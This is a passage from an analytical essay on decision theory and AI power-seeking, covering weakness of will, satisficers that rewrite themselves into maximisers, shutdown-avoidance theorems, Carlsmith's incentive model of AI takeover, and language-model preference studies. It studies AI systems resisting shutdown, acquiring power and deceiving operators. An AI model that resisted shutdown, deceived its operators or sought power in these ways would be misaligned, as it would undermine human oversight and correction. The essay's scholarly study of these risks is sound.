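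Marian's case also differs from a broken resolution because her goal simply disappears, whereas Holton's weak-willed person gives in to a desire that the resolution was meant to defeat.

Marian may have been akratic on the first day, however, if she judged that pressing the button was best and still didn't press it. A moment's weakness would then have made her lose her goal, whereas Tom can still paint his wall tomorrow. Such weakness is particularly dangerous to a goal that needs constant upkeep. If an agent has to press such a button every day and has a 99 per cent chance of doing so each time, the chance that it still has its goal after 100 days is about 37 per cent. A machine that can repair its weak will needs to do so only once, but it has to keep its goal until then.

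The possibility of losing a goal also changes which means are worth acquiring before it is lost. Suppose the workshop agent judges everything by its present values and has a probability *q* of still wanting paperclips after period 1. If it loses the goal, it will make none after that period. Building the tool is worth 2*gq* and producing is worth 10 + 20*q*, so it should build only if *g* exceeds 10 + 5/*q*. When *q* is 0.4, the threshold is 22.5, the same as for the agent with a present bias of 0.4. If *g* is 20, both agents produce in period 1 instead of building the tool.

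The two agents want different things in period 0. The agent with the present bias prefers to build and would give up paperclips to have its production line locked. The agent with the unstable goal already prefers to produce, and a lock would only make things worse. It would rather have Marian's button. With its goal secure, it would build and expect 40 paperclips instead of 18, so the button is worth up to 22 paperclips to it.

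## The person who will not rob a bank: restraint that is not weakness

Tom leaves his wall half blue because his will is weak, and Marian leaves hers because she has lost her goal. A person can also reject a useful means to his goals without losing those goals or being weak-willed. Thorstad is sure that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and won't abandon these for money.

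Thorstad is not akratic, since he judges it better to leave the bank alone and does so. A thief who has planned a robbery for months, believes it is the best thing he could do, and loses his nerve at the door is akratic, though he also goes home without the money. A stronger will would get the thief through the door, but it would not change what Thorstad does, because he is not failing to pursue anything he values more.

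Money would be useful to both the thief and Thorstad. The thief also judges that robbing the bank is rational, but he fails to act on that judgement. The money's usefulness does not make robbery rational for Thorstad, because the money is not worth what he would have to give up for it.

### Several values on one scale

A utility function can represent Thorstad's values. Suppose the money in the bank is worth 50 to him, and the harm to others, the unfairness and the lawbreaking are together worth −200. Robbing the bank is then worth −150, while going home is worth 0. A maximiser with these values goes home. Maximising therefore does not by itself make an agent ruthless, and the paperclip maximiser is ruthless because it values only paperclips.

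Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts that anyone could write down such a function for real decisions. A shopper may think that sustainability matters more than safety, but she can't say whether it matters three times as much or one and a half times. This is a fair objection to precise predictions, but it has little effect on the bank example, because Thorstad goes home under any weights that make the robbery count for worse than −50.

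Thorstad uses the example to show how much an argument for AI catastrophe has to establish. Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents will pursue things like money, is true of most people, including Thorstad, who hopes to receive a salary every month. But the argument needs what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such things to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded. Few people rob banks, and far fewer seek permanent control over everyone else. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people expect they would fail, but also because most people find ruling the world unappealing.

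A machine with slightly wrong values could still show restraint. If it cared a little too much about people drinking green tea, it would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. Thorstad describes two ways its values could be wrong enough to matter. In catastrophic underweighting, the agent gives far too little weight to some kinds of human disempowerment. In rapid swamping, it values something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs human disempowerment.

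A bank robber could have either fault. If he underweights the crime, counting it as only −20, robbing the bank is worth 50 − 20 = 30. If he counts it as −200, as Thorstad does, but the value of money to him rises in proportion to the amount, he will rob a bank that holds five times as much, because 250 − 200 = 50. If money could never be worth more than 100 to him, the crime would outweigh the money at any bank.

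Thorstad argues that nobody has shown that superintelligent machines are likely to have such faults. He asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. This is evidence that a model can recognise a value its instructions left out, but much weaker evidence of how heavily a more powerful machine would weigh that value when it acted.

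### Values about one's own conduct

Giving a robbery a utility of −200 treats it as a bad event, like a flood. Suppose a woman could prevent two bank robberies by committing one. If all she wants is fewer robberies, she should commit it, but she may refuse because she cares about not being a robber herself. Some writers on AI call agents virtue-driven if they act mainly from values of this kind, such as honesty or fairness.

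Whether honesty gives a machine a reason to seek power depends on the form the value takes. A machine that wants as little lying in the world as possible would lie to gain control of the newspapers if that would make them honest. A machine that wants to tell as few lies as possible over its own lifetime would not lie to make the newspapers honest, but it would tell one lie today to get a job that spared it from being pressed to tell five later. A machine that simply does not lie would refuse to tell either lie. Its honesty gives it no reason to seek power, though its other goals may, and it could still become very rich by honest means.

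A utility function can represent values about conduct if it scores the agent's actions as well as their results, as Shah's functions did for the twitching robot. Suppose the workshop agent can build its tool only by stealing parts from a neighbour. Building yields 40 paperclips and producing yields 30. If the agent counts the theft as −15, building is worth 25, so it produces. But a large enough gain would outweigh any penalty of this kind. If the tool made 30 paperclips a period instead of 20, building would be worth 60 − 15 = 45, and the agent would steal the parts.

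An agent that would never steal, whatever the gain, is harder to represent as a utility maximiser. It prefers 40 honest paperclips to 30, and 30 to any theft, but it will not trade the 30 for a gamble that offers the 40 with any risk of theft, however small. This violates the continuity axiom, as Bales's machine did with infinite suffering. The agent might also be unable to do much, since most acts carry some risk of wronging somebody.

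The prohibition could instead be part of the choice rule, so that the agent discards every act that involves theft and then maximises over the rest. While the rule is in force, the agent behaves as if it valued not stealing. But its values still rank building above producing by 40 to 30, so it has a reason to delete the rule, or to make another machine that will steal the parts. Omohundro expected the same of a machine that felt sick at the thought of changing its own code. An agent that values not stealing has no reason to remove its restraint, so restraint is likely to last longer when it comes from the agent's values. An agent restrained only by its choice rule is like the thief who loses his nerve, in that it still values the outcome it doesn't pursue.

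Values about conduct may matter less for prediction than one would expect. At the end of *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney notes that if agents can have an arbitrarily strong aversion to seeking power, we can't be certain that any given agent will seek it. But he suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's values, we should think it no more likely to be averse to seeking power than to be drawn to it. Agents might then still be more likely than not to seek power.

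Suppose power is worth 10 to an agent as a means, and its attitude to the act of seeking power is equally likely to add −20, 0 or 20. The totals are −10, 10 and 30, so it seeks power in two cases out of three. Without that attitude, it would seek power in all three.

Tarsney thinks the question needs a paper of its own. His suggestion depends on our ignorance, but we know something about the machines people build. Thorstad imagines an old lady whom he could either help across the street or rob. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he denies that he could easily have had the reverse values. Developers are surely more likely to train a machine to dislike stealing than to enjoy it. If the aversion in the example had a probability of 60 per cent and the other two attitudes 20 per cent each, the agent would seek power only 40 per cent of the time. Tarsney allows that real machines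 may have values that predictably disincline them to seek power. How much he and Thorstad disagree therefore depends on how reliably training can produce such values.

### Content with good enough

A satisficer can hold back without having competing values or scruples. Suppose the workshop agent wants at least 25 paperclips by the end of period 3 and has no use for more. Because machines sometimes break down, producing at once reaches the target with a probability of 0.90. Building the tool first leaves more spare capacity and raises the probability to 0.99. An agent that maximises its chance of success will build the tool, but a satisficer that is content with 0.90 may produce at once.

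It might still build, since both options are good enough and satisficing doesn't determine which it takes. If it considers its options in turn and stops at the first acceptable one, its choice depends on their order. Its restraint also depends on how easily it can meet its standard. It would have to build if it required a probability of 0.95, or if breakdowns became more common and producing succeeded only 85 per cent of the time.

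No utility function over success and failure represents this agent. Let success have utility *s* and failure *f*. If the agent is indifferent between the two options, then 0.90*s* + 0.10*f* must equal 0.99*s* + 0.01*f*, which is true only if *s* equals *f*. But then the agent would also be indifferent between these options and one with a 10 per cent chance of success, which it would reject.

People also use "satisficer" for an agent whose utility stops rising once it reaches a target. That agent is a maximiser with a capped utility function, so it still pursues the outcomes it values. In the discussion of Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a commenter compares the two kinds of agent using a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips. The expected number is 10, so an agent content with an expected 9 may accept this gamble, although it will almost certainly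 get nothing. An agent with its utility capped at 9 would much rather have 9 paperclips for certain.

*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes another alternative, an agent that tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target. If there are no breakdowns and the target is 30 paperclips, producing meets it exactly and building overshoots by 10. If the target is 32, the agent could meet it by building with probability 0.2 and producing otherwise, since 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 30 = 32.

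A satisficer that settles for a 0.90 chance of success when 0.99 would take no more effort is weak-willed, or akratic, only if it judges that it ought to take the better chance. It may admit that the other option is more likely to succeed without thinking that it ought to choose it. Philosophers who defend satisficing, such as Michael Slote, deny that a rational agent must choose the best option. *We Are Optimizers* objects that if Slote lowers the standard for rationality, calling a choice rational is no longer much of an endorsement. An agent that stops early to save time is easy to defend, because it is maximising once we count the time.

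Satisficing also doesn't limit the means an agent may use. A satisficer who needs 10,000 dollars, and whose first idea is to rob a bank, will rob it if that is likely enough to work. Moral theories that permit any act with a good enough outcome face a related complaint. In *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!*, Slater discusses a version that requires an outcome at least as good as the agent could achieve with a given level of effort, and argues that its verdicts should still worry us.

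### Whether a satisficer would stay one

Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself can easily reach its target by becoming a maximiser. Because a satisficer sometimes passes up the option with the highest expected utility, this change may raise expected utility and never lowers it, unless others penalise the agent for being a maximiser. If the satisficer's own plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, it may well choose to rewrite itself. Armstrong concludes that, without very well-designed safeguards, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

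Another commenter gives an example in which an agent can reach its target only by rewriting itself. Sally, who wants an expected 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, he offers her 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects 8.5. As a maximiser she would wait for the 10, so she would expect 9. She therefore makes herself a maximiser before the coin lands.

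Sally has to rewrite herself only because she can't stick to a plan. If she could resolve beforehand to refuse the 9 and stick to that, as Gallow's resolute chooser would, she would reach her target and remain a satisficer. The example also requires her to value the tenth paperclip. If her utility were capped at 9, her expected utility would be 8.5 whether or not she rewrote herself.

Armstrong's inequality shows that becoming a maximiser is good enough whenever staying a satisficer is, but not that a satisficer will prefer it. The workshop agent that is content with 0.90 can simply produce without becoming a maximiser, but satisficing gives it no reason to avoid the change. An agent that repeatedly picks at random from its acceptable options will probably become a maximiser eventually, and it would then rarely have a reason to change back. Another participant in the discussion points out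 that a satisficer could also reach its target by building a maximising machine to gather resources, and the machine might continue after the satisficer was content. To rule these options out, the agent would need to value something besides its target.

### Adding up the incentives

The philosopher Carlsmith (2025), in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, objects to arguments that find some incentive to seek power and stop there. He includes some of his own earlier work in this criticism. To predict what an agent will do, he compares its best way of seeking power illegitimately with the best thing it could do instead. The comparison depends on its chance of success and on four attitudes:

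- Ambition: how much it values the power it would gain.
- Inhibition: how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get the power.
- Failure aversion: how much it dislikes trying and failing.
- Satisfaction: how much it likes its best alternative.

His example is an employee who could steal about 10 million dollars by hacking her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with it, but she would have to lie, and then live abroad under another name. Suppose the money and the life abroad are together worth 100 to her, the lying and stealing count for −30, failure counts for −120 and her job is worth 20. Stealing is then worth 0.5 × (100 − 30) − 0.5 × 120 = −25, which is less than 20, so she keeps her job.

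| Chance of success | Lying and stealing | Stealing is worth | Her job is worth | She |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −30 | −25 | 20 | Keeps her job |
| 99% | −30 | 68.1 | 20 | Steals |
| 99% | −30 | 68.1 | 75 | Keeps her job |
| 99% | −90 | 8.7 | 20 | Keeps her job |

Money is equally useful to her in all four cases. Her employer could keep her honest by improving security or by making her job better, and her parents could have done so by bringing her up to hate stealing. Carlsmith notes that societies prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. He expects both approaches to remain relevant for AI.

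Carlsmith thinks that classic writing on AI risk could skip most of this comparison because it imagined a machine that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such a machine doesn't need to worry about failing, and its inhibitions matter less because it can probably find a route it doesn't mind taking. It would then try to take over even if it only slightly preferred the result to its best alternative. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence would be in this position. He doesn't think it's obvious, because somewhat weaker AIs would already be guarding against it and competing with it.

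Some values would restrain even that machine. If it finds ruling the world unappealing, as Thorstad says most people do, a different route won't help, because every route ends with it ruling the world. In Carlsmith's terms it lacks ambition, and having many routes to power does not make up for that. An aversion to lying is easier to work around, since the machine can look for a route that involves no lies. Tarsney similarly expects near-absolute power to tempt most maximisers unless their prospects without it are already very good or they would lose a lot by seeking it.

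Carlsmith's comparison concerns what is rational for an agent by its own standards. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he assumes that an AI trying to take over is making a rational choice from its own perspective. He separately requires the agent to be coherent enough to carry out its plan instead of abandoning it, so a weak will could stop an agent whose incentives all favour seeking power.

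A person can also lose restraint through weakness. When the employee has an even chance of success, she values keeping her job at 20 and stealing at −25, so she judges keeping her job better. If the sight of the open payment system adds a pull of 50 towards stealing, which she does not count as a reason, the total for stealing rises to 25 and she takes the money.

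## The shutdown choice: what power-seeking theorems say about optimal and imperfect agents

We could work out whether the employee would steal because we stipulated her values. Nobody knows the values of a future superintelligent machine, but several researchers have still tried to prove what it would probably do. Thorstad calls their results power-seeking theorems, and most concern a machine that can either let itself be switched off or stay on.

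### Eighteen ways out of twenty-four

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models an agent that moves among a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state or the chances of reaching each one. Every state has a reward, which the agent collects whenever it is there. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by *γ*, which is at most 1. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest total discounted reward. Shutdown is represented by a state that the agent cannot leave.

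Suppose an agent can shut down or stay on, and staying on lets it settle permanently in any of three other states, X, Y and Z. We assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four final states in some order. If the agent is patient enough to ignore what happens along the way, it shuts down only when shutdown has the reward of 4. This is true in six of the 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible assignments, and staying on is optimal in the other 18. Only the order of the rewards matters, so the count would be the same if they were 1, 2, 3 and 1,000.

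We can get the same result by swapping rewards. For each assignment in which shutdown is best, swapping shutdown's reward with that of X, Y or Z gives three assignments in which staying on is best. Different starting assignments never produce the same new assignment, so the six that favour shutdown yield 18 that favour staying on.

Turner and colleagues use swaps like these to define what is true for "most" reward functions. They take any reward function, rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many rearrangements favour each option. Staying on is optimal for most reward functions if, for every starting function, at least as many rearrangements favour staying on as favour shutting down. They prove that agents maximising their average reward over an unlimited future tend not to end up in any particular state where they could remain for good. Shutdown is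 such a state, and an agent that enters it can't reach any of the others. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost ends the game, while staying alive keeps thousands of other final states within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though few resemble the game's score.

In the power-seeking theorems, a state's power is the average, over many reward functions, of the best the agent could achieve from there. This leaves out the reward of the state the agent is already in, and the total is rescaled to keep it finite. If each reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to accept whatever reward it finds there. A state that offers a very patient agent a choice of two lasting outcomes has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws, and one that offers three has a power of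 3/4. An agent seeks power when it acts to reach states with more of it, so the agent in the shutdown example seeks power by staying on.

Power-seeking actions are not always optimal. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can move to a state with a power of 3/4 or to one with a power of 2/3. The less powerful state is the better choice two times out of three, because it gives quicker access to two of the three outcomes that the more powerful state can reach. The more powerful state is better only when the third outcome is best.

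### Choosing later and leaving things to chance

Staying on is better in most assignments because the agent can later choose among X, Y and Z. Suppose instead that one of the three is picked at random, with equal probability. Staying on is then worth the average of their rewards. If shutdown has a reward of 3, the others average 7/3 and the agent shuts down. If shutdown has a reward of 2, the others average 8/3 and the agent stays on. Staying on is now better in only 12 of the 24 assignments, although it still leads to three possible outcomes and shutdown to one.

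Gallow proves something similar for any single decision with no later choices to make. He again draws Sia's desires at random from all possible desires, so that the value we expect her to place on a world is the same for every world, and her attitude to one world is no evidence of her attitude to another. For any two acts, her desires are then equally likely to favour either. If her only decision were whether to shut down or stay on, she would be as likely to prefer shutting down as staying on.

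When there are more than two acts, random desires produce a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. An act that is certain to lead to one world is worth whatever Sia assigns to that world, which may be very high or very low. An act with equal chances of leading to four worlds is worth the average of four random numbers, which is usually near the middle. If her desires follow a normal distribution, the second act's likely values are half as spread out as the first's. Because Sia takes the act with the highest value, she seldom takes one with a middling value.

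The bias can be small. In Gallow's illustration, Sia's chances of choosing each of three acts are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. He also proves that in a choice among *n* acts, each has a probability of at least 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup>, which is 25 per cent for three acts. The bias also does not clearly favour survival, because if Sia is a novel and disruptive agent, keeping her alive may leave more to chance than ending her life.

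In decisions with several stages, Gallow finds that Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires and towards acts that give her more choices later. The second bias is why staying on is favoured in the shutdown example. He doesn't find a bias towards survival, resources, technology or better cognition as such. The biases he does find only make an act more likely than it would be if Sia chose at random, and she may still be more likely to do something else. A bias towards having choices need not threaten people. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might reduce Sia's options by leaving her with fewer agents to interact with.

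Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he objects that earlier theorems assume too much about agents' goals and circumstances. Turner's agents, for example, add up rewards over time, whereas Tarsney allows any utility function over the final outcomes of a decision tree, a diagram of successive choices and chance events. He argues that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we should treat every rearrangement of its utilities as equally likely and rule out no utility function in advance. He concludes that the idea contains "at least an element of truth", but that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals.

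An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose one option guarantees outcome A, while the other lets the agent aim for B or C, with a one-in-five chance of getting the one it didn't aim for. If the three outcomes have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 in some order, the second option is better in four of the six orders, but if the utilities are 0, 0.9 and 1, the first is better in four of the six. Which option most agents would take therefore depends on how close their second-best outcome is to their best.

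This difficulty disappears if an option lets the agent bring about any outcome it likes with certainty, because that option is at least as good as every other, whatever the agent's utility function. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is more useful for prediction when agents have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

### Dreamland

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the theorems don't establish that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, which the argument for catastrophe requires. An agent doesn't disempower anyone merely by staying on. In Turner's sense, an agent has power if it is well placed to achieve its goals, and those could include saving the whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they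 don't prove it. They can reply that resistance to shutdown matters in itself, because switching off a misbehaving machine is the obvious way to stop it. Thorstad agrees that it matters, but only if we have another reason to expect the machine to seek catastrophic power.

He also describes an easy way to reverse the count. Engineers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and can move around freely but never leave. Suppose Dreamland has nine states and the agent can still settle in X, Y or Z outside. If all twelve rewards are different, the best one lies outside Dreamland in only 3/12 of the assignments. Most reward functions would therefore send the agent to Dreamland, whereas with the original shutdown state, 18 out of 24 kept it from shutting down.

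Thorstad thinks this puts defenders of the theorem in a difficult position. If agents would go to Dreamland, engineers have an easy remedy for the danger. If a clever agent would instead notice that counting one sheep is much like counting another, and value all of Dreamland's states alike, then the number of states doesn't predict its choice, and the fact that shutdown is a single state doesn't predict much either.

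A defender can answer that we should count two states separately only if an agent's goals are likely to distinguish them. Most goals that people give machines concern the world outside, so they distinguish X from Y but not one sheep from another. Dreamland then counts as one outcome, and staying out of it is best for three out of four goals, as before. This answer seems right, but it requires knowing something about which goals are likely, and the bare count was supposed to work without that knowledge.

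Thorstad's other objection is that agents act on their own values, not on rearrangements of them. An agent that ranks shutdown above everything else will shut herself down, even if most rearrangements of her values would have kept her on. We can draw conclusions about other agents from those rearrangements only if the agents could easily have had the rearranged values. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be likelier than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. If designers made nine machines out of ten rank shutdown highest, those nine would accept it, however many rearrangements favoured staying on.

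The count still shows how much designers would have to get right. A designer who assigned the four rewards at random would have a one in four chance of getting a machine that accepts shutdown. With 99 other outcomes instead of three, the chance would be one in a hundred. Whether real designers do much better than chance is an empirical question about training.

Another objection in the 2024 paper is that the theorems model machines as simple learners, smart enough to disempower humanity but not to understand why they shouldn't. This objection is weaker, because a reward function can summarise whatever an agent has come to value, however complicated, including morality. But anyone who defends the theorems this way can't also assume that the agent would give morality little weight.

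### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, replace the set of all possible goals with the goals that fit an agent's training. They consider reinforcement learning, in which a system receives numerical rewards for its actions and adjusts its behaviour to get more. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. An agent that wants the coin and one that wants to reach the end behave identically in those levels. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

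The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited. Suppose the agent later can either enter a shutdown state or move among other states, all of them new to it. Swapping the rewards of these states doesn't change how well the agent did in training, so every swapped version of a reward function in the set also belongs to the set. The counting argument then works as before. If there are *n* suitable states to return to, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals in the set lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With three such states, that is again three quarters.

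The agent's patience determines which states are suitable. In this model the agent collects the shutdown reward once, but it can collect another state's reward repeatedly. Such a state counts towards *n* only if the expected discounted number of visits to it is greater than one. Suppose the agent first reaches a state on the tenth step and then stays there for ever. The discounted number of visits is *γ*<sup>9</sup>/(1 − *γ*), which is about 3.9 when *γ* is 0.9 but only 0.004 when *γ* is 0.5. Distant states like this one do not count for the less patient agent, so the theorem guarantees a smaller majority for avoiding shutdown, or none.

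Krakovna and Kramar thus partly answer the objection that designers don't choose goals at random. Designers shape goals through training, and the theorem covers only the goals that training leaves open. But it assumes that the agent's goal is chosen uniformly at random from these, and real training may favour some over others. The proof also requires the shutdown state, and everything else the agent can reach from the new situation, to be absent from training, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that had often shut down when asked during training. Krakovna and Kramar list these as simplifying assumptions and call for work to relax them. Thorstad expects broader training to leave fewer such surprises, since a system that has learned from text on nearly every subject is unlikely to confuse collecting keys with opening chests, as a simpler one did.

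### Rules other than maximising

The agents so far have all pursued their goals optimally. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replace this requirement with retargetability. A choice rule is retargetable from shutdown to staying on if every assignment of values that makes it favour shutdown can be rearranged to make it favour staying on. If each such assignment has *n* of these rearrangements, and no two assignments share one, then at least *n* times as many assignments make the rule favour staying on as make it favour shutdown.

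They illustrate this with Pac-Man, where the possible outcomes are a ghost, a cherry and an apple. Here are the results of applying the same kinds of rule to the shutdown example's four outcomes, which have values of 1 to 4.

| Choice rule | More likely to stay on | Evenly balanced | More likely to shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best outcome | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Takes the worst outcome | 18 | 0 | 6 |
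| Chooses with probability proportional to *e*<sup>value</sup> | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Picks at random from outcomes worth at least 3 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Picks at random from all outcomes | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Always shuts down | 0 | 0 | 24 |

The agent that takes the worst outcome is Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational planner. An observer who can't tell whether a machine pursues its values or their exact opposite can therefore make the same prediction about shutdown in either case. The satisficer, in the fourth row, has a weaker tendency to stay on, because in half the assignments shutdown and exactly one alternative are both good enough. Turner and Tadepalli also cover agents that take the best of a few random options, and quantilisers, which pick at random from the top fraction of their options.

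The random rule usually stays on regardless of what the agent values, because three of the four outcomes require staying on. It counts as retargetable because it never favours shutdown. A rule that sometimes favours shutdown is retargetable only if changing what the agent values changes what the rule does. The rule that always shuts down fails this condition.

Even an agent that follows the random rule needs some competence, because it has to bring about the outcome it selects. Turner and Tadepalli contrast driving to a random destination with turning the steering wheel at random. Shah's twitching robot is like the driver who turns the wheel at random, so counting possible destinations doesn't help predict where it will end up.

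An agent's abilities also limit how far new values can redirect it. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so rewards for treasure in other rooms can't change its behaviour. Suppose another algorithm can explore a few rooms further, but stays in the first room because a key there is worth more than a sword elsewhere. If the two rewards are swapped, it will fetch the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will usually be more retargetable, since much of what makes them impressive is that people can direct them to many tasks.

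It also matters whether an agent's values concern outcomes or the actions themselves. At the start of the game, the agent can climb down a ladder or take one of four other actions. Suppose those four all lead to death. If the agent responds to how attractive each action is, it will take one of the four under most assignments of value, and die. If it responds to the outcomes it could reach later, it will climb down under most assignments. The counting argument therefore gives reason to expect survival only from agents whose concern for later outcomes affects their present choice, and weakness of will can prevent that effect.

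### Which of the earlier agents respond to their values

The paperclip maximiser and Thorstad outside the bank both meet the condition, because they do what their values favour. The machine that makes 10 paperclips a period whatever happens doesn't meet it. The man with the tax return meets it in part. He would sign a completed form at once, but the value he places on filing isn't enough to make him fill in the form himself.

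Turner and Tadepalli prove their result for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. The dieter's rule also depends on temptation, which draws her to the cake however much she values the salad. Suppose an agent deciding whether to shut down similarly adds a pull towards shutdown that it does not count as a reason. With a pull of 1.5, the agent stays on in 12 of the 24 assignments instead of 18, because it also shuts down when shutdown is second best. With a pull of 2.5, it stays on in six. With a pull above 3, it always shuts down, whatever its values.

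Weakness of will can make a machine harder to switch off as well as easier. The pull could be towards staying on, as a fear of death might be. A pull of 1.5 in that direction makes the agent stay on in all 24 assignments, including the six in which it judges shutdown best.

A prohibition in the choice rule has the same effect as an overwhelming pull. Suppose an agent can stay on only by deceiving its operators. If its rule excludes deception, it shuts down in every assignment for as long as it keeps the rule.

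Agents with a present bias still respond to their values, but they need a larger future gain before they will acquire resources. In the three-period workshop, the maximiser builds the tool if it makes more than 15 paperclips a period, and the agent with a *β* of 0.4 builds it if it makes more than 22.5. If a useful tool is equally likely to make any amount between 10 and 30, the maximiser builds it 75 per cent of the time and the biased agent 37.5 per cent.

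With more time, the difference can almost disappear. If the agent has a single chance to build at the start of *N* periods, it does so when *g* exceeds 10 + 10/(*β*(*N* − 1)). For ten periods, this threshold is about 12.8, compared with 11.1 for the maximiser. For a hundred periods, the thresholds are about 10.3 and 10.1. Present bias is therefore a poor safeguard when an agent must choose now or never and its choice will bring benefits for a long time.

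It is a better safeguard when the agent is naive and can always build later. Such an agent keeps putting off building the tool unless 0.4*g* exceeds the 10 paperclips it gains by waiting, so the threshold for *g* is 25, which barely changes over a long horizon. The agent that never built the tool when *g* was 20 would build it at once if *g* were 26. A naive agent that has left useful resources alone for years could start acquiring them as soon as a slightly better opportunity came along.

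### Plans with many steps

An agent can also choose the right plan and fail to complete it. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, the agent completes each with an independent probability of 0.95, and it can't retry a failed step. The plan succeeds about 36 per cent of the time (0.95<sup>20</sup>). Raising the probability for each step to 0.99 increases the plan's success rate to about 82 per cent. A small improvement in follow-through can therefore make a large difference to what an agent achieves.

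Retries can make an even bigger difference. If the less reliable agent can retry each missed step once, with the same chance of success, it completes each step with a probability of 0.9975 and the whole plan about 95 per cent of the time. Weakness of will is therefore most disabling when a single lapse ruins the plan, as it may for a thief who loses his nerve in front of the guards. A dieter who eats cake one day can return to the diet the next.

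Turner and colleagues suggest measuring an imperfect agent's power by what it would actually achieve. Some sequence of actions would lead you to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. In the shutdown example, with rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1, a perfect agent that stays on has a power of 0.75. Suppose an imperfect agent needs the 20-step plan to reach its best outcome and ends up in X, Y or Z at random if the plan fails. Its power is about 0.59 if it has a 95% chance of carrying out each step, and about 0.70 if it has a 99% chance. Shutdown has a power of 0.5, so both imperfect agents still gain power by staying on, though the less reliable one gains much less.

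An agent that knows how unreliable it is may also choose differently. Suppose again that the rewards are 1 to 4, and that shutdown has a reward of 3. If the plan succeeds with probability *r*, staying on is worth 4*r* + (7/3)(1 − *r*), which exceeds 3 only if *r* is above 0.4. The agent with an 82 per cent chance of success therefore stays on, as a perfect agent would, while the agent with a 36 per cent chance shuts down. Across all 24 assignments of rewards, the first agent stays on in 18 and the second in 12.

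These figures assume that the agent judges its own reliability correctly. If the less reliable agent believes it will follow through, it stays on in all 18 assignments and then fails to complete its plan about two times in three. Refusing to shut down might take only one step, which the agent would carry out 95 per cent of the time. Such an agent could therefore be hard to switch off even though it usually fails to achieve what it stayed on for.

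## Language models: stated preferences, choices and follow-through

Researchers can now test real systems to see whether their values guide what they do. A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. With tools such as a web browser, it becomes an agent that can act as well as write. Experimenters can ask it what it prefers, watch what it does, and run it a hundred times from the same starting point, which is impossible with a person such as the dieter.

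### Answers that form a ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They made 23 language models choose between pairs of them. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so they treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is then

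Φ( (*μ*<sub>x</sub> − *μ*<sub>y</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>x</sub>² + *σ*<sub>y</sub>²) )

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If the means are one unit apart and each variance is a half, the model should pick *x* about 84 per cent of the time. If each variance is 2, the figure falls to 69 per cent.

Such utilities predicted the choices of more capable models more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples contained a cycle like the exploitable trader's, compared with the 25 per cent expected if a model chose at random.

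The finding has held up in newer models than the ones in this study, which included GPT-4o. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven later models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, using religions, animals, countries and policies as the outcomes. A single ranking for each model and type of outcome predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing, and the lowest figure was 88.9 per cent.

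A model's ranking of outcomes may be consistent but still depend on how the questions are asked. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) found that rewording questions about whether to sacrifice one person to save several shifted some models' answers by 69 to 100 percentage points, and argues that no wording gives privileged access to what a model values. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the two options in both orders and pooled the answers, so that a habit of choosing the first option would not look like a preference. But a model that always chose the first option would then appear indifferent between all outcomes, even though it had not compared them.

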